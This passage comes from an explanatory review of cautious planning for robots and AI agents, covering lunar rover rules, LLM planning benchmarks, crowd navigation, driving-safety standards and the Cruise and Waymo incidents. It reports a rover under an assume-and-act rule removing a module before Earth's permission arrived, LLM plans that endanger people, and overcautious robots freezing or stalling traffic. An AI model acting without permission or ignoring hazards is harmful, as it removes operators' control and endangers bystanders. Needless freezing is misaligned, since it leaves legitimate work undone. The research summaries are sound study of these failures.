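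Their example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so he dies with a probability of 84 per cent. If he steals at once, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals. Suppose the planner uses one theory that counts deaths and another that forbids any chance of stealing. Comparing just these two policies, and counting each theory's objection to an outcome once, gives:

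| Policy | Objections from counting deaths | Objections from the ban on stealing | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| steal at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hal should wait. Even if Carla dies after a theft, the theft is acceptable under a theory that counts deaths, because waiting was expected to lead to more of them. A constraint that nobody may die would have ruled out both stealing and waiting.

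The designer can also rank the theories. A theory that prefers a policy then blocks objections to it from lower-ranked theories. Hal steals if counting deaths ranks first and waits if the ban does. In both cases, the chosen policy has a non-acceptability of zero.

In a larger version with ten-minute steps, Kolker and colleagues combined a theory that considers only Hal's interests with one that considers only Carla's. With the two ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, and the policy's non-acceptability was 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing, also with equal rank, raised the figure to 0.237, but the planner still chose to steal. An absolute prohibition therefore no longer works as a constraint when it shares its rank with other theories. The increase of 0.128 matches the probability that Hal avoids arrest (0.8) and survives two steps without insulin (0.4²), so the ban apparently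 counted only in the runs where he lived long enough to break it.

The paper's encoding of such a ban causes another problem. It counts any positive probability of stealing as a full violation, so it rates two policies that might lead to theft as equally bad, even if one almost always does and the other almost never does. The ban therefore produces no attack between them. If every available policy carries some risk of a violation, the ban has no influence on the choice, whereas a person following the any-chance rule would be unable to act.

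Kolker and colleagues also depart from Hansson by looking back only from the end of each sequence of events, not from moments along the way. Someone might be unable to defend a choice during a long period of danger, even if everything later turned out well.

The same calculation gives consistent advice for the marksman. Suppose one theory forbids killing innocent people, judged by probability, and another counts deaths among the twenty people below. If the theories rank equally, the non-acceptability is 1 for shooting neither skier, 1.04 for shooting one, and 0.0784 for shooting both, so he should shoot both. If the prohibition ranks first, it blocks every objection to holding fire, and he should shoot neither, however unlikely it is that the skiers are innocent.

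## Experiments on what caution costs planners

Researchers have to measure how much longer a cautious planner takes to finish a job and how many accidents its caution prevents, because proofs and moral arguments cannot determine either. So far they have done so mostly in simulation.

### Repair robots on the Moon

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that is strict about some actions and relaxed about others. In the simulation, a rover maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A *foundation model* (a large general-purpose AI model) proposes the steps, and separate software decides whether the rover may carry them out.

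In one of the sixteen missions, a power unit has switched itself off. Resetting it doesn't help because a module inside has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory is unusable. The only working modules are inside units that are still running. Pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

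The software marks every relevant fact as true, false or undecided. Apart from a few surveyed facts such as where the equipment stands, only sensor readings can settle a fact. The inventory may be out of date and the foundation model may make things up, so their claims settle nothing. Each action has preconditions, and Huang and colleagues compared three rules for what the rover may do while some of them are undecided:

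| Rule | Reversible actions | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything (from a planner called K-replanner) | every precondition known to be true | every precondition known to be true |
| Act on assumptions (from a planner called FF-Replan) | no precondition known to be false | no precondition known to be false |
| Mixed rule (Huang and colleagues' own) | no precondition known to be false, and only one guess about each | every precondition known to be true |

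The mixed rule lets the rover reach for a spare that may not be there, because finding an empty slot wastes only seconds. It doesn't let the rover pull a module out of a running unit until operators on Earth have agreed. For irreversible actions, it works like the all-outcomes rule for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in. If a precondition is undecided, the rover may be in a state where the action would do lasting damage, so it has to delay the action.

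When the foundation model proposes an irreversible action too early, the software looks for the set of measurements that uses the fewest resources and would settle the undecided preconditions before any deadline passes. The rover takes those measurements first. If no such set exists, the rover stops and reports which action it cannot safely perform.

Huang and colleagues prove that under this rule no irreversible action runs with a false precondition, however bad the foundation model's plans or the inventory. The proof is by induction. The settled facts are true at the start, and each reading replaces an entry with the true value. If the rover cannot confirm what an action did, the affected facts are marked undecided again. Settled facts are therefore always true, including when an irreversible action begins.

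The proof assumes *sound measurement*, meaning that every definite sensor reading is correct. It also assumes that actions change only what they can change in the model, and that nothing else changes between the last reading and the action.

The main experiment had 28,000 simulated trials for each rule. A search program replaced the foundation model, and Huang and colleagues corrupted its plans, the inventory or the measurements at rates they chose. They counted an action as *hazardous* if it was irreversible and one of its preconditions was false. In the 21,000 trials with sound measurements, neither the mixed rule nor checking everything led to a hazardous action, but acting on assumptions did in about 7 per cent of trials.

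The zero mainly confirms that the software behaves as proved, since these trials were designed to satisfy the proof's assumptions. The failures of the assumption rule are more informative. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 trials under that rule that had included a hazardous action. In 1,405 of them, the rover had never checked the false precondition. In 616, an earlier check had been inconclusive, and in 12 the inventory was wrong. None of the false preconditions came from the errors the team had planted in the plans.

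The 7 per cent is an average over different missions, so the figure for any one mission may be quite different. Huang and colleagues also ran 28,000 trials of the repair that needs permission under each rule, with Earth refusing about half the time. Under the assumption rule, the rover removed the module before the reply arrived in all but one trial, and in 14,169 of those cases Earth would have refused. Under the mixed rule, the rover never removed the module without permission.

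They then put a foundation model in charge of a rover in a detailed physical simulation. In 58 runs under the mixed rule, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. The software held back all 23. In 36 runs under the assumption rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, the rover delivered cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover cannot pick it up. Caution helped the rover complete that mission, which it did in 5 of 7 runs under the mixed rule and 2 of 9 under the assumption rule.

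### The time spent on checking

Huang and colleagues measured mission times on nine of the missions, including the ones with unexpected faults or wrong records. The foundation model attempted each mission three times under each rule:

| | Check everything | Mixed rule | Act on assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of 27 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time (seconds) | 1,097.5 | 991.3 | 800.9 |
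| Median time ratio | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Median number of physical actions | 32 | 24 | 21 |

The *time ratio* is the length of a run divided by that of the fastest successful run on the same mission under any rule. By this measure, the mixed rule is almost as fast as acting on assumptions, while checking everything is much slower. However, the mixed rule's plain median is 24 per cent higher than the assumption rule's, and checking everything adds only another 11 per cent. The plain medians mix short missions with long ones, which is a reason to prefer the ratio, but with three runs per mission neither measure is precise.

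The measurements took little time. Both cautious rules spent a total of 39.9 seconds measuring before irreversible actions across all 27 runs. Usually the rover only had to read a label, which takes 5.7 seconds. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what any rule must spend if it requires knowledge before an irreversible action, and the mixed rule met that bound in 17 of 19 cases.

Checking everything added 21 rounds of measurement before reversible actions. These rounds took only 68.6 seconds in total. Most of the extra mission time came from the additional physical actions around them.

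The order of actions also mattered. In one delivery, the inventory had mixed up the locations of three items. The median run took 1,177 seconds under the mixed rule and 412 under the assumption rule. Reading the label required an empty gripper, but the rover had already picked up the cargo on the foundation model's instructions. It had to put the cargo back, read the label and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes. A planner that scheduled the reading first would have avoided most of this delay.

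The rule that checks everything can also leave the rover unable to make the checks it needs. Under this rule, the rover sometimes didn't know whether it was holding something, or what it was holding. It needed an empty gripper to read a label, but it could only put an item down on a surface known to be free, and it had to read labels to find out which surfaces were free. The rover got stuck this way in 319 of the 21,000 trials with sound measurements, and those 319 trials ended only when the planner reached its limit on calls. The mixed rule let the rover try a surface that might be occupied, and none of its trials ended this way.

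These mission times exclude the foundation model's response time, because the simulation stopped the clock during each call. Planning calls took a median of 744 seconds per run under the mixed rule, 1,080 when checking everything and 681 when acting on assumptions. Including that time would make checking everything, the strictest rule, look worse.

Spacecraft today often take a more cautious approach, following procedures written in advance and stopping whenever something unexpected happens. Huang and colleagues wrote such procedures in PLEXIL, a language for executing plans. The procedures completed none of the seven missions with unexpected faults or an occupied destination, while the foundation model under the mixed rule completed 20 of 21 runs. The procedures were faster on three routine deliveries, taking a median of 464 seconds compared with 1,201 for the foundation model.

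### Wrong readings and dropped cargo

To test the assumption of sound measurement, Huang and colleagues made some of the readings wrong at random:

| Chance that a reading is wrong | Trials with a hazardous action under the mixed rule |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five settings) | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

A wrong reading does harm only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action, and most readings don't concern one. In the physical simulation, 40 of the rover's 5,537 readings (0.72 per cent) were wrong, which is well within the range of error rates at which no hazardous actions occurred.

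That margin is less secure than it looks, because each setting had 1,000 trials, and seeing no hazards in that many trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. The planner and the inventory made no errors in these trials. The wrong readings were also independent of each other, whereas low sun or a dirty camera could spoil many readings at once. Some sensors were much less accurate than average. For example, the camera that checks whether the gripper is holding anything was wrong 3 times in 64.

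The definition of a hazardous action also leaves out a common accident, dropping an item. The rover dropped things 10 times in 196 attempts to pick up or place an item, and five runs under the mixed rule failed because an item ended up out of reach. These actions don't count as hazardous because Huang and colleagues classify actions by their intended effects, and picking something up is normally reversible. Under the all-outcomes rule, a drop is an alternative outcome that the rover cannot undo. A constraint that no cargo may end up on the ground would therefore forbid every pick-up, and the rover could deliver nothing. The mixed rule protects the rover from acting on false information but not from chance failures in carrying out an action.

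### Language models that guess and language models that look

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for language models to plan when part of the world is hidden. In the main task, the model has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows which room holds the coin but not which rooms connect. An *aggressive* planner guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin and plans again when a move fails. A *conservative* planner relies only on connections it has seen, so it plans as far as an unexplored room, looks around and continues from there.

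The team ran 100 such problems with each of three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In one version, the aggressive planners also received statistics about the maps, for example that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of them. The planners solved nearly every problem, but at different costs. Averaged over the three models, the results per problem were:

| Planner | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
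|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Compared with an aggressive planner without statistics, the conservative planner makes 0.58 more calls per problem and avoids 2.76 failed attempts. It is the better choice if a failed attempt is more than about a fifth as bad as a call. Compared with an aggressive planner that has the statistics, it makes 1.84 more calls and avoids 1.49 failures, so it is better only if a failure is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a call. The difference between the planners grows with the distance to the coin. When the coin was five or six rooms away, the conservative planner averaged 6.6 calls, and the aggressive planner without statistics averaged 4.2 failures.

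A failed attempt in this experiment does no harm, because the simulator rejects the impossible move and leaves everything as it was. The study calls fewer failures "safety", but it measures how often a planner's guesses are wrong. If a wrong guess about a door could send a robot down a staircase, a comparison based on the number of calls would be irrelevant.

The comparison with statistics also mixes the effect of having the statistics with the effect of treating them as true, because the conservative planners never received them. Huang and colleagues count even using a statistic to choose which room to explore first as guessing. A planner that used the statistics to decide where to look, but not what to treat as true, might need fewer calls without failing more often. Janson and colleagues' robot uses its guesses about unseen obstacles this way, but this comparison did not include such a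 planner.

The aggressive planners had the best possible statistics, because the team calculated them from the test problems themselves. When the models translated a problem into a formal description for ordinary planning software, they often recorded likely connections as certain. Gemini-3-Flash contradicted known facts 0.79 times per problem with the statistics, compared with 0.47 times without them. In some cases it put back a likely connection after an observation had ruled it out. Wrong statistics would probably do more damage, but the study didn't test any.

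Writing formal descriptions also introduced errors. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative version failed 1.59 times per problem, almost always because it did not update the agent's position. The experiments also included household tasks, in which an agent finds an object and puts it somewhere in another room. DeepSeek-Flash solved only 63 per cent of these with conservative descriptions and 75 per cent with aggressive ones, and failed more than ten times per problem with both. When DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each planned directly on the 100 household problems, caution again reduced failures and increased the number of calls.

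On the coin task, a compromise worked fairly well, with the planner guessing at first and becoming conservative after a certain number of failures. With the statistics, it took 2.9 calls and about one failure per problem. But the planner switches only after a failure, which is too late if the first wrong guess does permanent damage. The lunar rover's mixed rule avoids this problem because it depends on the kind of action, not the number of mistakes so far.

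### Dangers that nobody points out

In both of these experiments, the researchers told the planner which facts an action depends on. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether language models detect dangers that nobody has pointed out. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 planning tasks for robots. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe.

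Each task has a formal description of the actions, like the factory robot's, and every action has one certain outcome. Some actions also have a danger condition. For example, placing the knife on the table is dangerous if a child is near the table. The language model is given the fact that a child is near the table, but not the danger condition. A program checks whether the model's plan reaches the goal and whether it ever triggers a danger.

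Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview was the best at planning and failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks, but its plan was dangerous in 28.3 per cent (28.7 in the body of the paper). GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest. It produced a working plan for 99.5 per cent of the tasks, and 81.4 per cent of those plans were safe, compared with 48.2 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working plans.

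A weak planner can look unsafe just because few of its plans work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how often a plan avoids danger when the checker treats every action in it as possible. Across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of working plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, while the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38 to 57 per cent. A model's overall rate of safe, working plans was close to the product of the two shares. Larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked, and much less because they were better at avoiding danger.

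A typical task takes about five actions, and the safe plan needs one more action than the dangerous one. When safety required more extra actions, the models had more difficulty solving the task safely, but no more difficulty solving it at all. They also had more difficulty with dangers such as breaches of privacy or social norms than with burns or collisions, although tasks with the first kind of danger had shorter plans on average.

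Ordinary planning software had no such difficulty once it had the danger conditions. Zhang and colleagues kept a task only if the software could find both a safe and an unsafe plan for it, so every task in the benchmark has a safe solution that the software can compute. The language models lacked the list of constraints, which a planner that follows the all-outcomes rule would also need. Without a constraint about children and knives, the rule would let the robot leave the knife on the table.

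The percentages don't estimate how often a working robot would do something dangerous. Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because they were difficult for a panel of seven models. A language model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that passed the automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues tested the commercial models in November 2025, so the scores don't describe later ones. Real conditions could also be harder than the benchmark. When they added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the rate of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans nearly every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 points.

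### The robot that froze in a crowd

The best-known example of a planner failing because it is too cautious is what Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called the *freezing robot problem*. When a robot moves through a dense enough crowd, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, although people walk through the same crowd without trouble.

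Uncertain predictions are one cause. Suppose a robot can locate a person to within half a metre, and this margin grows by half a metre for every second the robot predicts ahead. Four seconds from now, a person in the middle of a five-metre-wide corridor could be anywhere across it. If the robot has to avoid every possible position, a single pedestrian blocks the way. Earlier researchers had therefore tried to narrow the predictions.

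Trautman and Krause argued that even if a robot knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence, a dense crowd might leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through because others make room for them. A planner that predicts people's paths without accounting for how they respond to the robot prepares for a crowd in which nobody steps aside. This is another case of preparing for combinations of events that rarely occur together.

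They predicted all the paths jointly, including the robot's, and gave little weight to combinations in which people and robot come too close. They tested this on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, where the planner took the place of one pedestrian. Its paths were about as good as the real pedestrian's, or better. A planner that only narrowed its predictions was still far too cautious.

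In recordings, though, pedestrians cannot react to the robot. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) followed up with 488 runs of a real robot in a busy university cafeteria. The best version of the joint model did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control, at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version. Cautious predictions therefore didn't make the robot safer, perhaps because a robot that stops or swerves in a crowd gets in people's way.

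Relying on people to make room weakens the safety guarantee, because someone looking at a phone may not step aside. Under the all-outcomes rule, the designer would have to include that possibility, and the robot would freeze again. The joint model instead treats it as unlikely. That may be reasonable for a small, slow robot in a cafeteria, where a collision is a bump, but much less so for a forklift.

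### Running times and hand-written behaviour

Tumato does its cautious work before the robot moves, so a long calculation doesn't slow the robot down on the factory floor. The two models that Vermaelen and Holvoet timed show how the work grows:

| | Factory robot | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| States | 32 | 2,688 |
| Actions | 8 | 18 |
| Time to compute the policy | 2 to 3 seconds | about 75 seconds |
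| Constraints at the end of the calculation | 5,266 | 5,545 |

The larger model has 84 times as many states but took only about 30 times as long. Tumato solves a separate problem for each state, which may be why the number of constraints hardly changed. If the time grew in proportion to the number of states, ten more yes-or-no variables would increase it from 75 seconds to about 21 hours. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Vermaelen and Holvoet call the results preliminary. They add that Tumato slows down when it must find the best way back to safety from many unsafe states, because it can no longer stop at the first solution. Using state rules instead of reaction rules also made the problem slightly larger, but it stayed within the same order of magnitude.

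Vermaelen and Holvoet didn't measure how much productive time is lost to the safety rule, but their example gives some indication. To get from workstation 2 to workstation 1, the robot drives to the corridor (duration 2) and then to the workstation (duration 10). Stopping the conveyor first adds 1, or about 8 per cent. The developers assigned these durations as rough relative values, so the example shows only that the rule can add little time when a safe alternative is readily available.

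A later study, *An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025), compared Tumato with the usual alternative, writing a robot's behaviour by hand. Participants with different levels of computing experience programmed a robot's behaviour, and the researchers compared their programs with ones made in Tumato. They looked at how well the robots did their jobs, how safe they were, how they coped with uncertain outcomes, and how easily the programs could be extended or changed. They concluded that writing behaviour by hand gives developers some flexibility but lacks Tumato's safety guarantees, and that Tumato helps most with complexity and uncertain outcomes.

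The evaluators had helped to develop Tumato, so an independent repetition would carry more weight. Part of the result also follows from Tumato's design, since a hand-written program has no built-in safety check like Tumato's. And participants who overlook an outcome when they write a program could also overlook it when they describe the actions to Tumato.

### The strict rule against a probability limit

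None of these experiments compares the all-outcomes rule with a risk threshold on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues' lunar rules don't use probabilities, and the tests with language models didn't limit the chance of harm. Moldovan and Abbeel came closer by varying the required probability that their simulated Mars rover would get home. But when they required 100 per cent, the rover couldn't explore at all, so their results give no useful measure of performance under the strict rule.

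The lunar missions would suit such a comparison. A planner with a risk threshold could estimate how often the inventory is wrong and skip a check when the chance of a false precondition is small enough. Based on the measured times, skipping a 5.7-second label reading would shorten a 990-second mission by less than 1 per cent, a small gain for risking permanent damage. Skipping the check when the gripper is already full would save about eight minutes, but a planner could save most of that time without the risk by reading the label before picking up the cargo.

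A fair test would also have to include wrong probabilities and missing outcomes, because the two rules respond differently to these errors. With a perfect model, the threshold can only add to the planner's options, since any plan with no risk also meets a limit of 1 per cent. It is harder to compare a planner whose probabilities are somewhat wrong with one whose list of outcomes is somewhat incomplete, counting both the harm they cause and the work they leave unfinished.

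## How automated driving and nuclear safety decide what is foreseeable

Standards bodies and regulators choose some of the outcomes that carmakers and nuclear operators must plan for, because a mistake would harm other drivers, pedestrians and people living near a reactor. The car or reactor has to stay safe in every outcome on the list, and most of the argument is about which outcomes to include.

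### A following distance for self-driving cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other vehicles. No action by the car can guarantee that none of them will hit it, so a rule against entering such positions would prevent it from driving at all.

The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, also reject test mileage as a way to prove safety. They want at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Showing that a car meets this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and testers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

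Their alternative, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. A careful driver makes reasonable assumptions about the worst other people will do, rather than preparing for everything they could physically do. RSS requires the car's plan to be safe in every outcome those assumptions allow. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, although another driver may still hit it.

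The simplest case is one car following another on a single lane. Let *v*ᵣ and *v*ᶠ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. In the worst foreseeable case, the front car brakes at the highest assumed rate, *B*. The rear car accelerates at a rate *a* until it responds, and then brakes only at its guaranteed minimum, *b*. The distances are as follows:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ.
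2. It then needs another (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) to stop.
3. The front car stops within *v*ᶠ²/(2*B*).

Because the rear car brakes less hard, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The rear car therefore needs a gap of at least

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*ᶠ²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response takes half a second, *a* is 3 metres per second squared and *b* is 4. The rear car may then need 139.4 metres to stop, and the gap depends on how hard the front car might brake:

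| Hardest braking assumed for the front car (m/s²) | Its stopping distance (m) | Required gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour, if each is 5 m long and keeps this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.3 | 83.2 | about 1,220 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 94.4 | about 1,090 |
| could stop instantly | 0 | 139.4 | about 750 |

The last row treats every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. But assuming a lower limit on the front car's braking can allow a collision. If the rear car keeps a distance of 83.2 metres and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car may hit it at about 9.5 metres per second. The rear car avoids the collision if it brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared instead of the guaranteed 4.

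The rear car's brakes matter even more. Raising its guaranteed braking from 4 to 8 shortens the first gap from 83 metres to 21. A manufacturer can test its own car's brakes, at least on the surfaces it expects, but it can't know what brakes the car in front has. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed limits, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

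If the front car slows down and the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake, after its response time, at no less than its guaranteed rate until the gap is long enough again or the rear car has stopped. Braking is the safe default action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes within the limit and doesn't reverse.

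When several cars are nearby, an automated car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and follows the strictest, so it doesn't have to examine combinations of cars. This works only because Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't require the front car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind it and brake for the one ahead at the same time.

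*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the car-following rule with a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof, and confirmed that the modelled cars don't collide in the direction of travel. The proof takes the braking limits as given. A proof also can't determine where RSS should draw the line between assertive and aggressive driving, which *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

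### Industry standards

In 2022, IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions that models like RSS need. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of driving scenarios (IEEE, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*). The assumptions concern how people and vehicles move. The aim is to help the car drive safely without constraining it unnecessarily (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022).

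IEEE 2846 lists the quantities that need a limit but does not set their values. For example, a car following another must assume a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but the developer has to decide whether that rate is 8 or 10 m/s². IEEE (2024) added a guide, IEEE 3321, on how to choose such values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and check the results.

People from the industry led this work. A status report from IEEE (2022) lists an outgoing chair from Intel (Mobileye's owner), an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber. Such companies know a lot about how road users behave, but they gain if the assumptions let their cars drive less cautiously. That is one reason to let a public authority set the figures, as Mobileye's researchers proposed.

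ISO 21448, another standard from 2022, deals with outcomes that nobody has listed. It covers *functional insufficiencies*, where a system does harm although nothing in it is broken. For example, a camera may work as specified but be unable to recognise a person lying on the road. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, then search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard therefore relies on both a list of known hazards and a judgement, made first by the developer, about how much harm may come from hazards not on the list.

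Both standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

### The careful human driver in the UN rules

United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. Some of its limits are numerical. For example, the minimum gap behind another car is 6.7 metres at 20 km/h, 15.6 metres at 40 km/h and 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, according to the text on the legal research site Lexploria.

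With the assumptions used above and a front car that brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared, RSS would require a gap of 32.6 metres at 60 km/h. In that model, the UN gap is long enough only if the rear car can brake at 4.7 metres per second squared or more, which a modern car can easily do on a dry road.

The original regulation also has a formula for cars that cut in. If the other car is slower by *v* metres per second, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is longer than

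*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the time to impact at which braking at 6 metres per second squared is just enough to match the other car's speed, and the 0.35 seconds allows time to respond. If a car cuts in travelling 5 metres per second slower than the automated car, the automated car must avoid a crash whenever the gap is more than 3.8 metres. The regulation doesn't require it to avoid a crash at smaller gaps.

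For situations without such a formula, the text refers to what a "competent and careful human driver" could do. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes two mathematical models of such a driver. If the model driver would avoid the accident in a scenario, that scenario counts as preventable, and the automated car must avoid the accident too. Like the reasonable person test in law, this approach bases the standard on what a good driver would prevent, so nobody has to list everything that might happen.

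The European Commission (2022) set type-approval rules specifically for fully driverless vehicles in the EU. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum had adopted a worldwide regulation on 24 June 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object to the draft, numbered 185. If more than a fifth of them object, it fails; otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

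The new rules use few numbers. According to Connected Automated Driving's summary, their central principle is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence, and monitor its vehicles in service. According to committee records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

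The meaning of the central terms is still under discussion. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer would explain how it determines the careful driver's level, and manufacturers could use different approaches. The engineering association SAE proposed, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that a weakness should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity, which would bring probabilities into the definition.

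The experts also disagreed about what belongs on the list. According to records in GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from Sentient Futures wanted to count animals as "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether counting animals as road users would mean cars had to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting.

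| Document | Who draws the line | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2846 | an industry group names the assumptions, developers choose the values | published, voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | published, voluntary |
| UN Regulation 157 | governments, partly through formulas and model drivers | in force |
| EU rules of 2022 | the European Commission | in force |
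| UN Regulation 185 | manufacturers argue their case to an approval authority | not yet in force |

The United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind the numbered UN regulations. Robotaxis in San Francisco operate under California permits, and two events there show problems that a designer's list of foreseeable events can miss.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crossed an intersection next to a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman on the crosswalk and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi ran her over and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

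Koopman's (2024) *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The pull-over was a safety measure meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop, though Koopman points out that nobody guarantees that the risk there is minimal. The taxi had classified the crash as a side impact. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that it had also incorrectly located both the woman and itself, according to the summary in CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. It might have dragged her up to 100 feet, but it detected an abnormal wheel movement and stopped, still without detecting that it had trapped somebody.

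Almost five seconds before the Cruise taxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software didn't account for that possibility. When she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would still have avoided her. These data make it hard to accept the Cruise staff's description of the first part of the crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman concludes that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

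The second part has a different cause. The taxi pulled over, which is harmless after many collisions, because it was wrong about the state it was in. It had braked for an unidentified object that its software classed as possibly a person. Under the all-outcomes rule, it would have stayed where it was for as long as a person might be underneath. Exponent applied something close to the careful-driver test and reached the same answer, finding that an alert human would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

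Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install new software that would keep them stationary in similar cases, Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

The case proves that a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can cause severe injury, and the second-by-second record shows how. Estimating how often this happens would take more than one case. It would require counting the pull-overs after collisions, including those that went well, and comparing the result with what human drivers do. Koopman adds that the reports are partly redacted and probably show Cruise in a favourable light.

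He also suggests that the designers may have wanted the taxi to clear the road so quickly because stranded robotaxis had blocked San Francisco streets several times that year, and the company had faced heavy criticism for it.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Two years later, robotaxis caused problems by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune (2025) reported from videos on social media that Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and that some stopped in the middle, so other cars had to swerve around them.

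Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote operator for confirmation, a check the company had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited in traffic for an answer.

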